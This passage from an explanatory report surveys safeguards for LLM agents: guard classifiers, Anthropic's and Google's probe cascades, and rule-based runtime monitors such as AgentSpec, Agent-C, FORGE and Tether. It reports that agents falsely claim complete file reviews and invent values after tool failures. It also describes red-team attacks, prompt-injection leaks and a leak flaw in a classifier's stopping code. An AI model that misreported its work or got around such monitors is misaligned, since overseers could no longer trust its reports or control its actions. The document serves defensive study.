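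Such false reports are common even among current models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even under a lenient test that counted a file as seen if one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. In 80% of those runs, the agent's report claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

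Code can determine which files an agent opened, but only a language model can interpret what the agent's report claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that claim checks miss false claims and raise false alarms, and recommends using them to support human review.

The log can also be misleading. *AgentSWE* (2026) points out that a completed log entry doesn't prove that the action had the intended effect. A tool may also report success but return nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. When the tool signalled an error, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the status was "ok" but the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45% of the model's responses presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining.

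A check that reads only the status field would miss these cases. Sethi and colleagues had the model state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. This lowered the rate of dishonest responses across all failure types from 14.1% to 0.9%. Simple code can also read the statement and hold back the answer when retrieval failed.

In AgentHallu's terms, comparing the agent's report with the log can catch a missing tool call if the agent claims it made the call. If the check also reads the tool results, it can catch the 46 retrieval cases in which the agent misrepresented what it found. It can't catch errors that the agent reports accurately, such as an unnecessary call or a false claim repeated from a user or a web page. It also does little to catch planning and reasoning errors, unless they lead the agent to misreport what it did. The brother's ticket would pass the check because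 the agent reported a booking and the log contains one.

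## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers against a content policy

If a passenger asks the airline's agent how to make a poisonous gas, a correct answer would pass every hallucination check. A guard model instead checks whether a prompt or an answer breaks a content policy. It is a classifier, usually a small language model.

### From a policy to a verdict

To build a guard model, developers divide the policy into categories, such as violence, sexual content and self-harm. They collect thousands of labeled prompts and answers, including harmless ones that resemble violations, and fine-tune a language model to predict the labels. At runtime, the guard model returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with the name of the category. The operator can also compare the probability it assigns to "unsafe" with a threshold.

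Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is an early example. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues explain in *DynaGuard* (2025) that Meta trained it on a fixed set of categories. An operator can describe a new category in the model's prompt, but the model does not adapt well to rules that have little to do with toxic content. Guards with a fixed policy are fast and cheap. However, changing the policy usually means retraining the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

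The usual categories also leave out most of what a business cares about. Hoover and colleagues give the Air Canada refund as an example. A refund promise is not violent, sexual or hateful, so it falls outside the categories that a guard like Llama Guard screens for.

### Guards that read the operator's policy

A newer kind of guard takes the policy as part of its input. The airline could write "Do not promise a refund on an economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking" and change the rule the next day without retraining the guard.

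Hoover and colleagues trained such a guard, DynaGuard, on 40,000 different policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", had language models expand these to 5,000, and combined the rules into policies. Language models then wrote conversations that followed or broke each policy. GPT-4o labeled the conversations one rule at a time, because general language models judge best when given a single rule. DynaGuard was trained on the harder task of reading the whole policy at once and deciding whether the agent broke any of its rules.

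The test set has 543 conversations, with policies of up to 91 rules that do not appear in the training data. The table gives F1 on these conversations and the average F1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks.

| Guard | Custom policies | Safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| WildGuard (fixed policy) | 0.21 | 0.80 |
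| Llama Guard 3 (fixed policy) | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The two guards with a fixed policy are nearly useless on custom rules, even though WildGuard does about as well as DynaGuard on the safety benchmarks. DynaGuard's result is less impressive than it looks, because if about half of the 543 conversations contain a violation, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67. DynaGuard's developers also created the test, and the only commercial model in the main comparison is a small one from 2024.

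OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025 with open weights, also read the policy at run time. They reason in writing before they return a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends supplying the policy at run time because developers can revise it repeatedly until it works. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the written reasoning can contain invented content that does not match the policy the model was given.

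In OpenAI's internal test, the models received several policies at once and had to classify each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. These scores are low partly because a text counts as wrong if the model misjudges it under even one policy. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. An airline with several policies would probably do better to check them one by one, although this would cost more.

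OpenAI also lists two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy, and the reasoning takes a lot of time and computation. A company with one stable and important policy may therefore want to train a dedicated classifier.

### Error rates in 2026 tests

Published error rates for guards vary enormously. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports these results over a collection of safety benchmarks:

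| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful answers missed | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 46% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict setting) | 5% | 18% | 85.7% |

Llama Guard 4 did about as well as Llama Guard 3. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard missed far fewer harmful prompts, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower, so it must have flagged many more harmless ones. Much of the difference therefore comes from how readily each guard flags text, which an operator can partly change by adjusting the threshold.

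The false alarm rate depends just as much on which harmless texts the testers choose. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged less than 0.1% of the texts in five ordinary datasets. Harmless prompts in safety benchmarks often resemble harmful ones, so false alarm rates measured on those benchmarks are probably higher than an airline would see with its passengers. Guards with similar F1 scores can also raise very different numbers of false alarms. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (2026), Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that their company's guard came within one F1 point (out of 100) of the strongest open guard but flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. In *TRACE* (2026), a test of 18 guards, Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content.

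Checking the answer can cause fewer false alarms than checking the prompt, because an alarming question often gets a harmless answer. In one test in *SelfGrader* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts when it screened the prompts themselves, but only 1.0% when it screened the answers from Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model.

All these tests count every harmful prompt equally, whether or not the main model would have answered it. A guard that blocks a request the model would have refused anyway adds no protection. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured guards separately on requests the main model answered and requests it refused, using 647 harmful requests and Google's Gemma-4-31B as the main model. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. Each guard's threshold was the score at which it flagged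 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

The requests came in several versions, and the table uses the version that Gemma answered most often (340 of the 647).

| Guard | AUROC | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
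| Linear probe on Gemma | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |

Every guard did worse on the requests where its verdict mattered. The probe missed 79% of them despite its high AUROC, because its threshold was set to allow few false alarms. The four text guards flagged between 76% and 99% of requests in the version that Gemma almost always refused, so a benchmark made of such requests would make them all look good.

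Karne attributes the gap to the main model and the guards relying on similar cues, so they miss the same requests. Better training data can narrow the gap. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on suitable examples raised its recall on requests the main model answered from 24% to 89%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can avoid this problem by testing the model and the guard together and counting only the harmful answers that get past both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports such a test for a pair of guards that protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical weapons.

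The constitution in the name is a policy in ordinary language that lists forbidden and allowed content. For example, it forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples of chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category on both lists, and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates, paraphrases and otherwise alters these examples to produce more. Another model generates attempts to get around the safeguards, so the classifiers learn to recognize those too. The developers add a large pool of harmless text and fine-tune two smaller Claude models on the result. If the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples instead of paying people to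 label them.

The first classifier screens the user's prompt. The second screens the answer as the main model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer. During training, the estimate gradually changes from the current token's score to the highest score so far, because the software cannot undo a stop.

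To test the classifiers, Sharma and colleagues generated thousands of attempts to extract forbidden information, using techniques absent from the training data. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded. With the classifiers, less than 5% did. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

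The paper is better known for another result, in which human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a method that worked on all ten test questions. They were testing an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of real traffic. They never tested the version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. That version's low attack success rate was measured in automated tests using ten chemical-weapons questions.

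The testers found a fault outside the classifiers. After the second classifier flagged an answer, the software sometimes sent the user up to 128 more tokens. An operator therefore needs to test the code that acts on a classifier's result as well as the classifier itself.

### The cost of a cascade

Adding almost a quarter to the compute needed for every answer is a lot for a check that rarely finds anything. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has also used a lot of compute at OpenAI, up to 16% of the total in some launches. A cascade reduces this by running a check that needs little compute on everything and a more demanding one only on the cases the first cannot settle.

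If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost per case is

c₁ + e·c₂

If a first check uses 1 unit of compute per message and passes 5% of messages to a second check that uses 100, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per message, compared with 100 if the second check ran on everything. The second check accounts for five of those six units, so halving the share of messages passed to it would save 2.5 units, while reducing the first check's compute to zero would save only 1.

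Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check, because each one only triggers the second check. But a bad case that the first check misses never reaches the second. If the first check passes on 95% of the bad cases and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low, which raises e, the share of cases sent to the second check, and so requires more computation.

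The saving also depends on the policy. Questions about chemical weapons are rare, so a first check can clear nearly all traffic. An airline screening for false refund promises might find that 40% of its conversations mention refunds. If the first check could not tell which of those contained false promises, the average cost in the same example would be 41.

### Probes as the first stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic turned its classifiers into a cascade. The company first replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt, since some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The new classifier caught more attacks but used 50% more compute.

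Next, Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that uses about a third as much compute and passes about 10% of traffic on to the second. By the formula, the two stages together use 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute that the second classifier would use on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. They report that total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second classifier, so the cascade accounts for a factor of only about 1.8.

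Because the first stage now accounted for most of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the main model's activations, the same kind of detector that others have trained to find hallucinations. They estimate that for an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

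The probe must score unfinished answers, but its training labels apply to complete exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. The developers therefore gave more weight during training to the tokens the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not raise an alarm. In a test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger of the two classifiers.

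In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. For these, the software combines both opinions:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and classifier scores are both raw, before conversion to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. The probe's score never triggers a refusal by itself. Combining the two scores works better than using the classifier alone because the probe and classifier tend to make different errors.

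Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those queries. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or one query in 2,000, for refusal. That figure includes any harmful requests, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is lower.

| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
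|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier for the exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The eightfold reduction in compute shown in the table fits the formula. The probe uses almost no compute, so the last system uses about 0.055 times as much as its second classifier, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. If the first system in the table increased the main model's compute by about as much as the 2025 classifiers did, the last one would increase it by less than 1%.

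The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older number came from a different policy and sample of traffic. They measured 0.073% for the previous generation themselves. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

The evidence that it is the most robust of the four is also thin. At the first system's rate of weaknesses, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, they would yield one or none almost half the time. The test questions and the rewards for testers also changed between systems. The table does support the conclusion that the probe allowed the check to run with much less compute, without an obvious loss of protection.

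### Google's probes for Gemini

Google built a similar cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds instead of one. If s is the probe's score for a prompt, the rule is:

- s ≤ τ₁: allow
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: ask a larger language model, whose verdict is final
- s ≥ τ₂: block

With τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 0.95, for instance, the software would allow a prompt that scores 0.03, block one that scores 0.97 and send one that scores 0.4 to the larger model. The upper threshold avoids running the larger model on obvious cases, but it also lets the probe block a harmless prompt without a check by the larger model, which Anthropic's system does not allow.

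Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, which created a problem for the first stage. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. They trained it only on shorter prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector got wrong.

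| Test prompts | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding, short | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: ordinary coding, very long | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmful: short | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful: very long | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful: over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

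The selected probe performs about as well as the language model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In conversations of several turns, however, it misses about twice as many harmful requests. Both wrongly flag questions about computer security far more often than ordinary prompts, so people who defend computer systems for a living would get many more false alarms than other users.

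A cascade in which the probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade may be no more accurate than Flash. Its main advantage is its lower cost. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash would by itself cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the larger saving presumably comes from sending fewer prompts or from those prompts being shorter than average.

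The research informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the paper gives no refusal rate on live traffic to compare with Anthropic's 0.05%. It also covers only prompts, so it does not show how well such a probe would stop a harmful answer partway through. Attackers can lower any of the detection rates in this section by adapting to the particular check, and Kramár and colleagues write that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

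## Fixed rules that check an action before it runs

A deterministic gate looks up facts and applies a fixed rule to a tool call before the call runs, as in the airline experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Many of an airline's rules can be checked this way. For example, whether a booking is less than 24 hours old depends only on a timestamp in the database. Such rules don't need a classifier, which estimates whether a text breaks a policy and is sometimes wrong. Given the same call and the same data, the gate always returns the same verdict, however the passenger words her request.

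### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and no later step can undo the violation. Formally, every run σ that breaks the policy has a finite beginning σ′ such that every run starting with σ′ also breaks the policy.

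"The agent never cancels a booking that does not qualify" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the moment of the cancellation. "Every passenger who qualifies eventually gets her refund" is not a safety property, because the refund could still arrive however long she has waited, so a monitor can't detect a violation at any step. A deadline would make the violation detectable, but stopping the agent at the deadline would not issue the refund.

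Schneider described these monitors as security automata. An automaton is in one of several states, and each state permits certain actions, some of which move the automaton to another state. For example, an airline's automaton could start in the state "identity unknown", which lets the agent check a customer's identity but not view a reservation. A successful check moves the automaton to "identity known", which permits both. If the agent tries something the current state does not permit, the monitor stops it.

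Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own, and showed that these can enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop the agent. Suppose an agent that rebooks a passenger must not cancel her old flight unless it also books a new one. A monitor that can only stop the agent must allow or block the cancellation before it is clear whether a booking will follow. An edit automaton can hold the cancellation back and release it only together with a booking. But this requires the agent to continue without the result of the held call, and agents normally wait for each result before choosing the next step.

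### Rules about a single call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement action. The airline's cancellation rule could look like this, with "!" meaning "not":

```
rule @block_ineligible_cancellation
trigger
    cancel_reservation
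check
    !booked_within_24_hours
    !cancelled_by_airline
    !business_class
    !insured
enforce
    stop
end
```

The rule applies only if all four conditions are true. Each condition is a short Python function that a developer writes separately and that looks up the booking in the database. Suppose the agent tries to cancel two economy bookings, both made three days ago:

| Condition | Booking without insurance | Booking with insurance |
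|---|---|---|
| Not booked within 24 hours | True | True |
| Not cancelled by the airline | True | True |
| Not business class | True | True |
| Not insured | True | False |
| Result | The rule applies and the call never runs | The rule does not apply and the call runs |

In AgentSpec, "stop" ends the agent's whole task, which is harsh on a passenger who may have other questions. A rule can instead trigger a predefined action, such as a transfer to a member of staff, or let the agent plan something else after it receives details of the rule it broke. A rule can also require the user's approval. That works when a person's own agent is about to transfer money, but here the user is the passenger, who would approve her own refund.

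Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. Their counts add up to 422 attempts to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). In two categories, which account for 58 of the attempts, they found that the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those attempts raises the share to 91%, which is presumably the basis for the paper's claim of over 90%. They inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of the 333 harmless, and let those run.

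In a simulated household, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, before the rules were added and none afterward. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a driving simulator, all runs complied with the rules. Wang and colleagues report an added delay of milliseconds.

The rules were written by hand from descriptions of the same risks used to test them, so the results show that the language can express these rules but provide much less evidence about hazards that nobody foresaw. The conditions can also be crude. One household rule permits pouring water only onto listed objects, so it would block watering an unlisted plant. A rule that searches code for a particular delete command would miss a program that deletes files in another way.

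### Rules about the order of calls

The retail store in τ-bench requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it does anything else. In one test case, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, the model that reads an operator's policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity. Looking up an order is usually fine, so a rule has to consider what happened before the lookup.

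Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions. The rules are written in a language with terms such as Before and After. For example, a store's rule might let the agent look up an order only if an earlier call found the customer by email and that customer owns the order. Agent-C keeps a trace of all tool calls, their results and the relevant stored data. For each proposed call, a solver checks whether the trace would still satisfy every rule with that call added.

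Agent-C can run this check while the model is still writing the call. If the function name or an argument would break a rule, Agent-C goes back to that point, makes the offending text less likely and has the model write it again. It repeats this until the call complies or the retries run out. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. Commercial providers do not expose all of them, so with closed models Agent-C has to request the whole call again.

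The table gives results on τ-bench. Conformance measures how well the agent followed the rules, and utility is the share of tasks it completed correctly while following them.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, as it did for the gate that Zhang and colleagues tested. The rise in utility is more informative, because a check that only blocked calls could easily have lowered it. The effect was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

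Kamath and colleagues also ran open models with AgentSpec rules, and the models reached 82% conformance, compared with 38% without guardrails. They write that earlier monitors of this type cannot express rules about stored data. But AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, which a developer could connect to the database. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules.

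### Rules about what influenced an action

An agent that reads a harmless page and then sends an email has done nothing wrong, but the same email may be a leak if the agent has read a page with planted instructions and a confidential file. Even the order of the calls is not enough to identify a leak, especially if one agent read the file and another sent the email.

FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. The central rule in their example denies an action if three things are true of it:

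```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers chains of events of any length. If an airline's research agent reads a planted web page and summarizes it for a second agent, an email the second agent writes based on that summary is also tainted. The same kind of definition tracks secrets. Other rules can require an earlier event, such as a supervisor's approval of a compensation certificate before the agent issues it.

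A matching Deny rule always overrides an Allow rule. If neither kind matches, the operator's chosen default applies. Any fact missing from the database counts as false, which can be dangerous or safe depending on the rule. If the software fails to mark a web page as untrusted, the rule above does not apply and the email goes out. If it fails to record a supervisor's approval, the approval rule blocks a legitimate certificate.

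Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks with planted instructions. They report that about as many attacks succeeded as with an existing information-flow defense, but the agent completed substantially more of its tasks. Their guarantee depends on the software intercepting every action before it takes effect and recording influences correctly, and on the rules expressing what the operator wants.

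### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow rules label each piece of data, and the label stays with the data whenever it moves. These rules check whether a value came from a source that the agent may use for this purpose, whereas the origin checks on tool arguments only check whether the value has a source at all.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model extracts values from untrusted text, such as emails and web pages, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the rules. If a passenger asks the agent to email her itinerary to the address in her profile, but a web page has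 supplied a different address, a rule can block the email. However, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so labels alone would not block a refund that a passenger requests but is not entitled to.

Schneider showed that a monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies exactly. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on whether the email would have changed if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what happened. The monitor therefore has to apply a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless actions.

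*Tether* shows how this works in practice. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, designed it for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, and illustrate it with three commands:

1. The agent uploads a harmless report to GitHub. Tether allows this because the report has the label "public".
2. The agent copies a confidential list of servers over the report. Tether allows this too, but the report now has the label "sensitive".
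3. The agent repeats the upload from step 1, word for word. Tether denies it.

The text of a command often does not show what it will do. Tether therefore runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, records the requests it makes to the operating system and holds back anything it tries to send over the network. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles an edit automaton, which holds actions back until they are known to be allowed. The approach works well for files, but an airline cannot use it to test a cancellation in another company's booking system, because it cannot copy that system.

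If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. This causes some false alarms but helps Tether miss fewer leaks.

The rules and the engine that applies them are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved, among other things, that the order of the rules does not affect the verdict and that a denied action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. An operator can also prove that a set of rules has a particular consequence, such as blocking network access after the agent reads a confidential file. The proofs do not cover the step that infers what a command did, which Sistla and colleagues tested on many generated inputs.

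Tether was tested on 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless trajectories from two benchmarks of coding agents. It blocked every attack classed as in scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the in-scope harmless trajectories on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes actions that reach into databases or background programs, which Tether can detect and block but cannot trace in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule. An airline using Tether would still need its cancellation rule, because a forbidden cancellation changes a database without leaking data.

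The delay these checks add is poorly documented. In a table of six enforcement systems, Dantas and colleagues list a figure in milliseconds only for AgentSpec, and they found none for Agent-C. They also found no study that measured how the checks affect total task time. Tether must run each command in its sandbox and wait for the verdict before the command's effects become real. Its prototype uses Lean's own evaluator, and Sistla and colleagues suggest a compiled version for heavier use.

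### Turning a written policy into rules

Each of these systems enforces the rules it receives, so an error in the rules goes straight into the verdicts. One of Agent-C's own examples has such an error. The store's policy requires that a refund go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this as follows, and call the result faithful:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
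|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". The rule no longer requires an "existing" gift card, so it would accept a gift card number that the agent had made up. The store's software may well reject such a number.

Language models can write rules too. Wang and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, write rules from three sample rules and a description of each agent and its tools. For the coding and household agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household agent, the paper's abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which means that the rules missed 29% of the hazards. One of the paper's tables contradicts this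 by listing 95.56% as the share of hazards caught.

Dantas and colleagues call translation the bottleneck of the whole field. Their main evidence comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which language models correctly translated between 24.8% and 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. The problems involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. In a typical problem, the goal is to turn each of several towers of blocks upside down. The model has to write down the starting position and the goal, and software then checks whether its version describes the same problem as the reference.

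GPT-4o, without extra training, was right 24.8% of the time. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, was right 34.2% of the time after fine-tuning on such problems. In many of the wrong answers, the models made the trivial mistake of declaring types for the objects, as PDDL files often do, although the files they had been given did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

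None of the problems contains a rule about what an agent may do, and the models tested are two years old, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how often a current model would mistranslate a refund policy. It is more useful for learning how to detect mistakes. 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations described a problem that a planning program could solve, but about 70% of all its translations were solvable and described the wrong problem. An airline that only checks whether its translated rules run without errors could miss most of the mistakes. It would do better to run the rules on past cancellations that staff have already decided, including some that the rules should allow.

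### How certain the survey's figures are

Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for nine claims with GRADE, a system from medical research with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Two claims are rated moderate. The other seven are rated very low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Four of the nine claims concern the systems and translations discussed here.

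| Claim | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are well formed | At least four studies | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are correct | One benchmark | Very low |
| Runtime rules reach 100% conformance in closed domains | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very low |

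Even these ratings are generous by the standard of GRADE's guidelines, which start observational studies at "low". Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "high" and mark it down, and they advise readers who prefer GRADE's starting point to lower each rating by one level. The review may also have missed relevant work. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten older ones that all three would have included.

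The survey's best-known figure on enforcement, a 65.37% fall in unsafe actions, comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which relies on learned probabilities rather than a fixed rule. ProbGuard uses 30 recorded runs of a task to learn how likely the agent is to move from one situation to another, for example from "stove on, agent in the kitchen" to "stove on, agent elsewhere". It then estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or prompts it to reconsider. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a simulated household.

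| Response when the estimate falls below 0.9 | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Prompt the agent to reconsider | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The 65.37% is the relative drop from 40.63% to 14.07%. It measures how well a request to reconsider worked, and the agent was free to ignore that request. Dantas and colleagues write in one place that the completion rate stayed at 80.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59.38% to 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original rate.

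ProbGuard has the best-documented delay of the systems here. Calculating the probability afresh takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. If the software calculates all the probabilities in advance, each check takes between 5 and 50 milliseconds, depending on the number of situations. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee, which would need at least 530 in the household tests. They also had to record runs of each task beforehand, which would be difficult for an airline whose passengers keep bringing new problems.

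### Which policies suit fixed rules

Baracaldo distinguishes policies with strict definitions from those with fuzzy ones, and hard (deterministic) enforcement from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's judgment. A list of forbidden words is strict, and simple code can enforce it. "Prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a classifier. "Prevent sycophancy" (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) is fuzzier still, and no deterministic method exists for it. She accepts soft enforcement in such cases because nothing better is available. She criticizes enforcement by prompt only for strict policies, which code could enforce.

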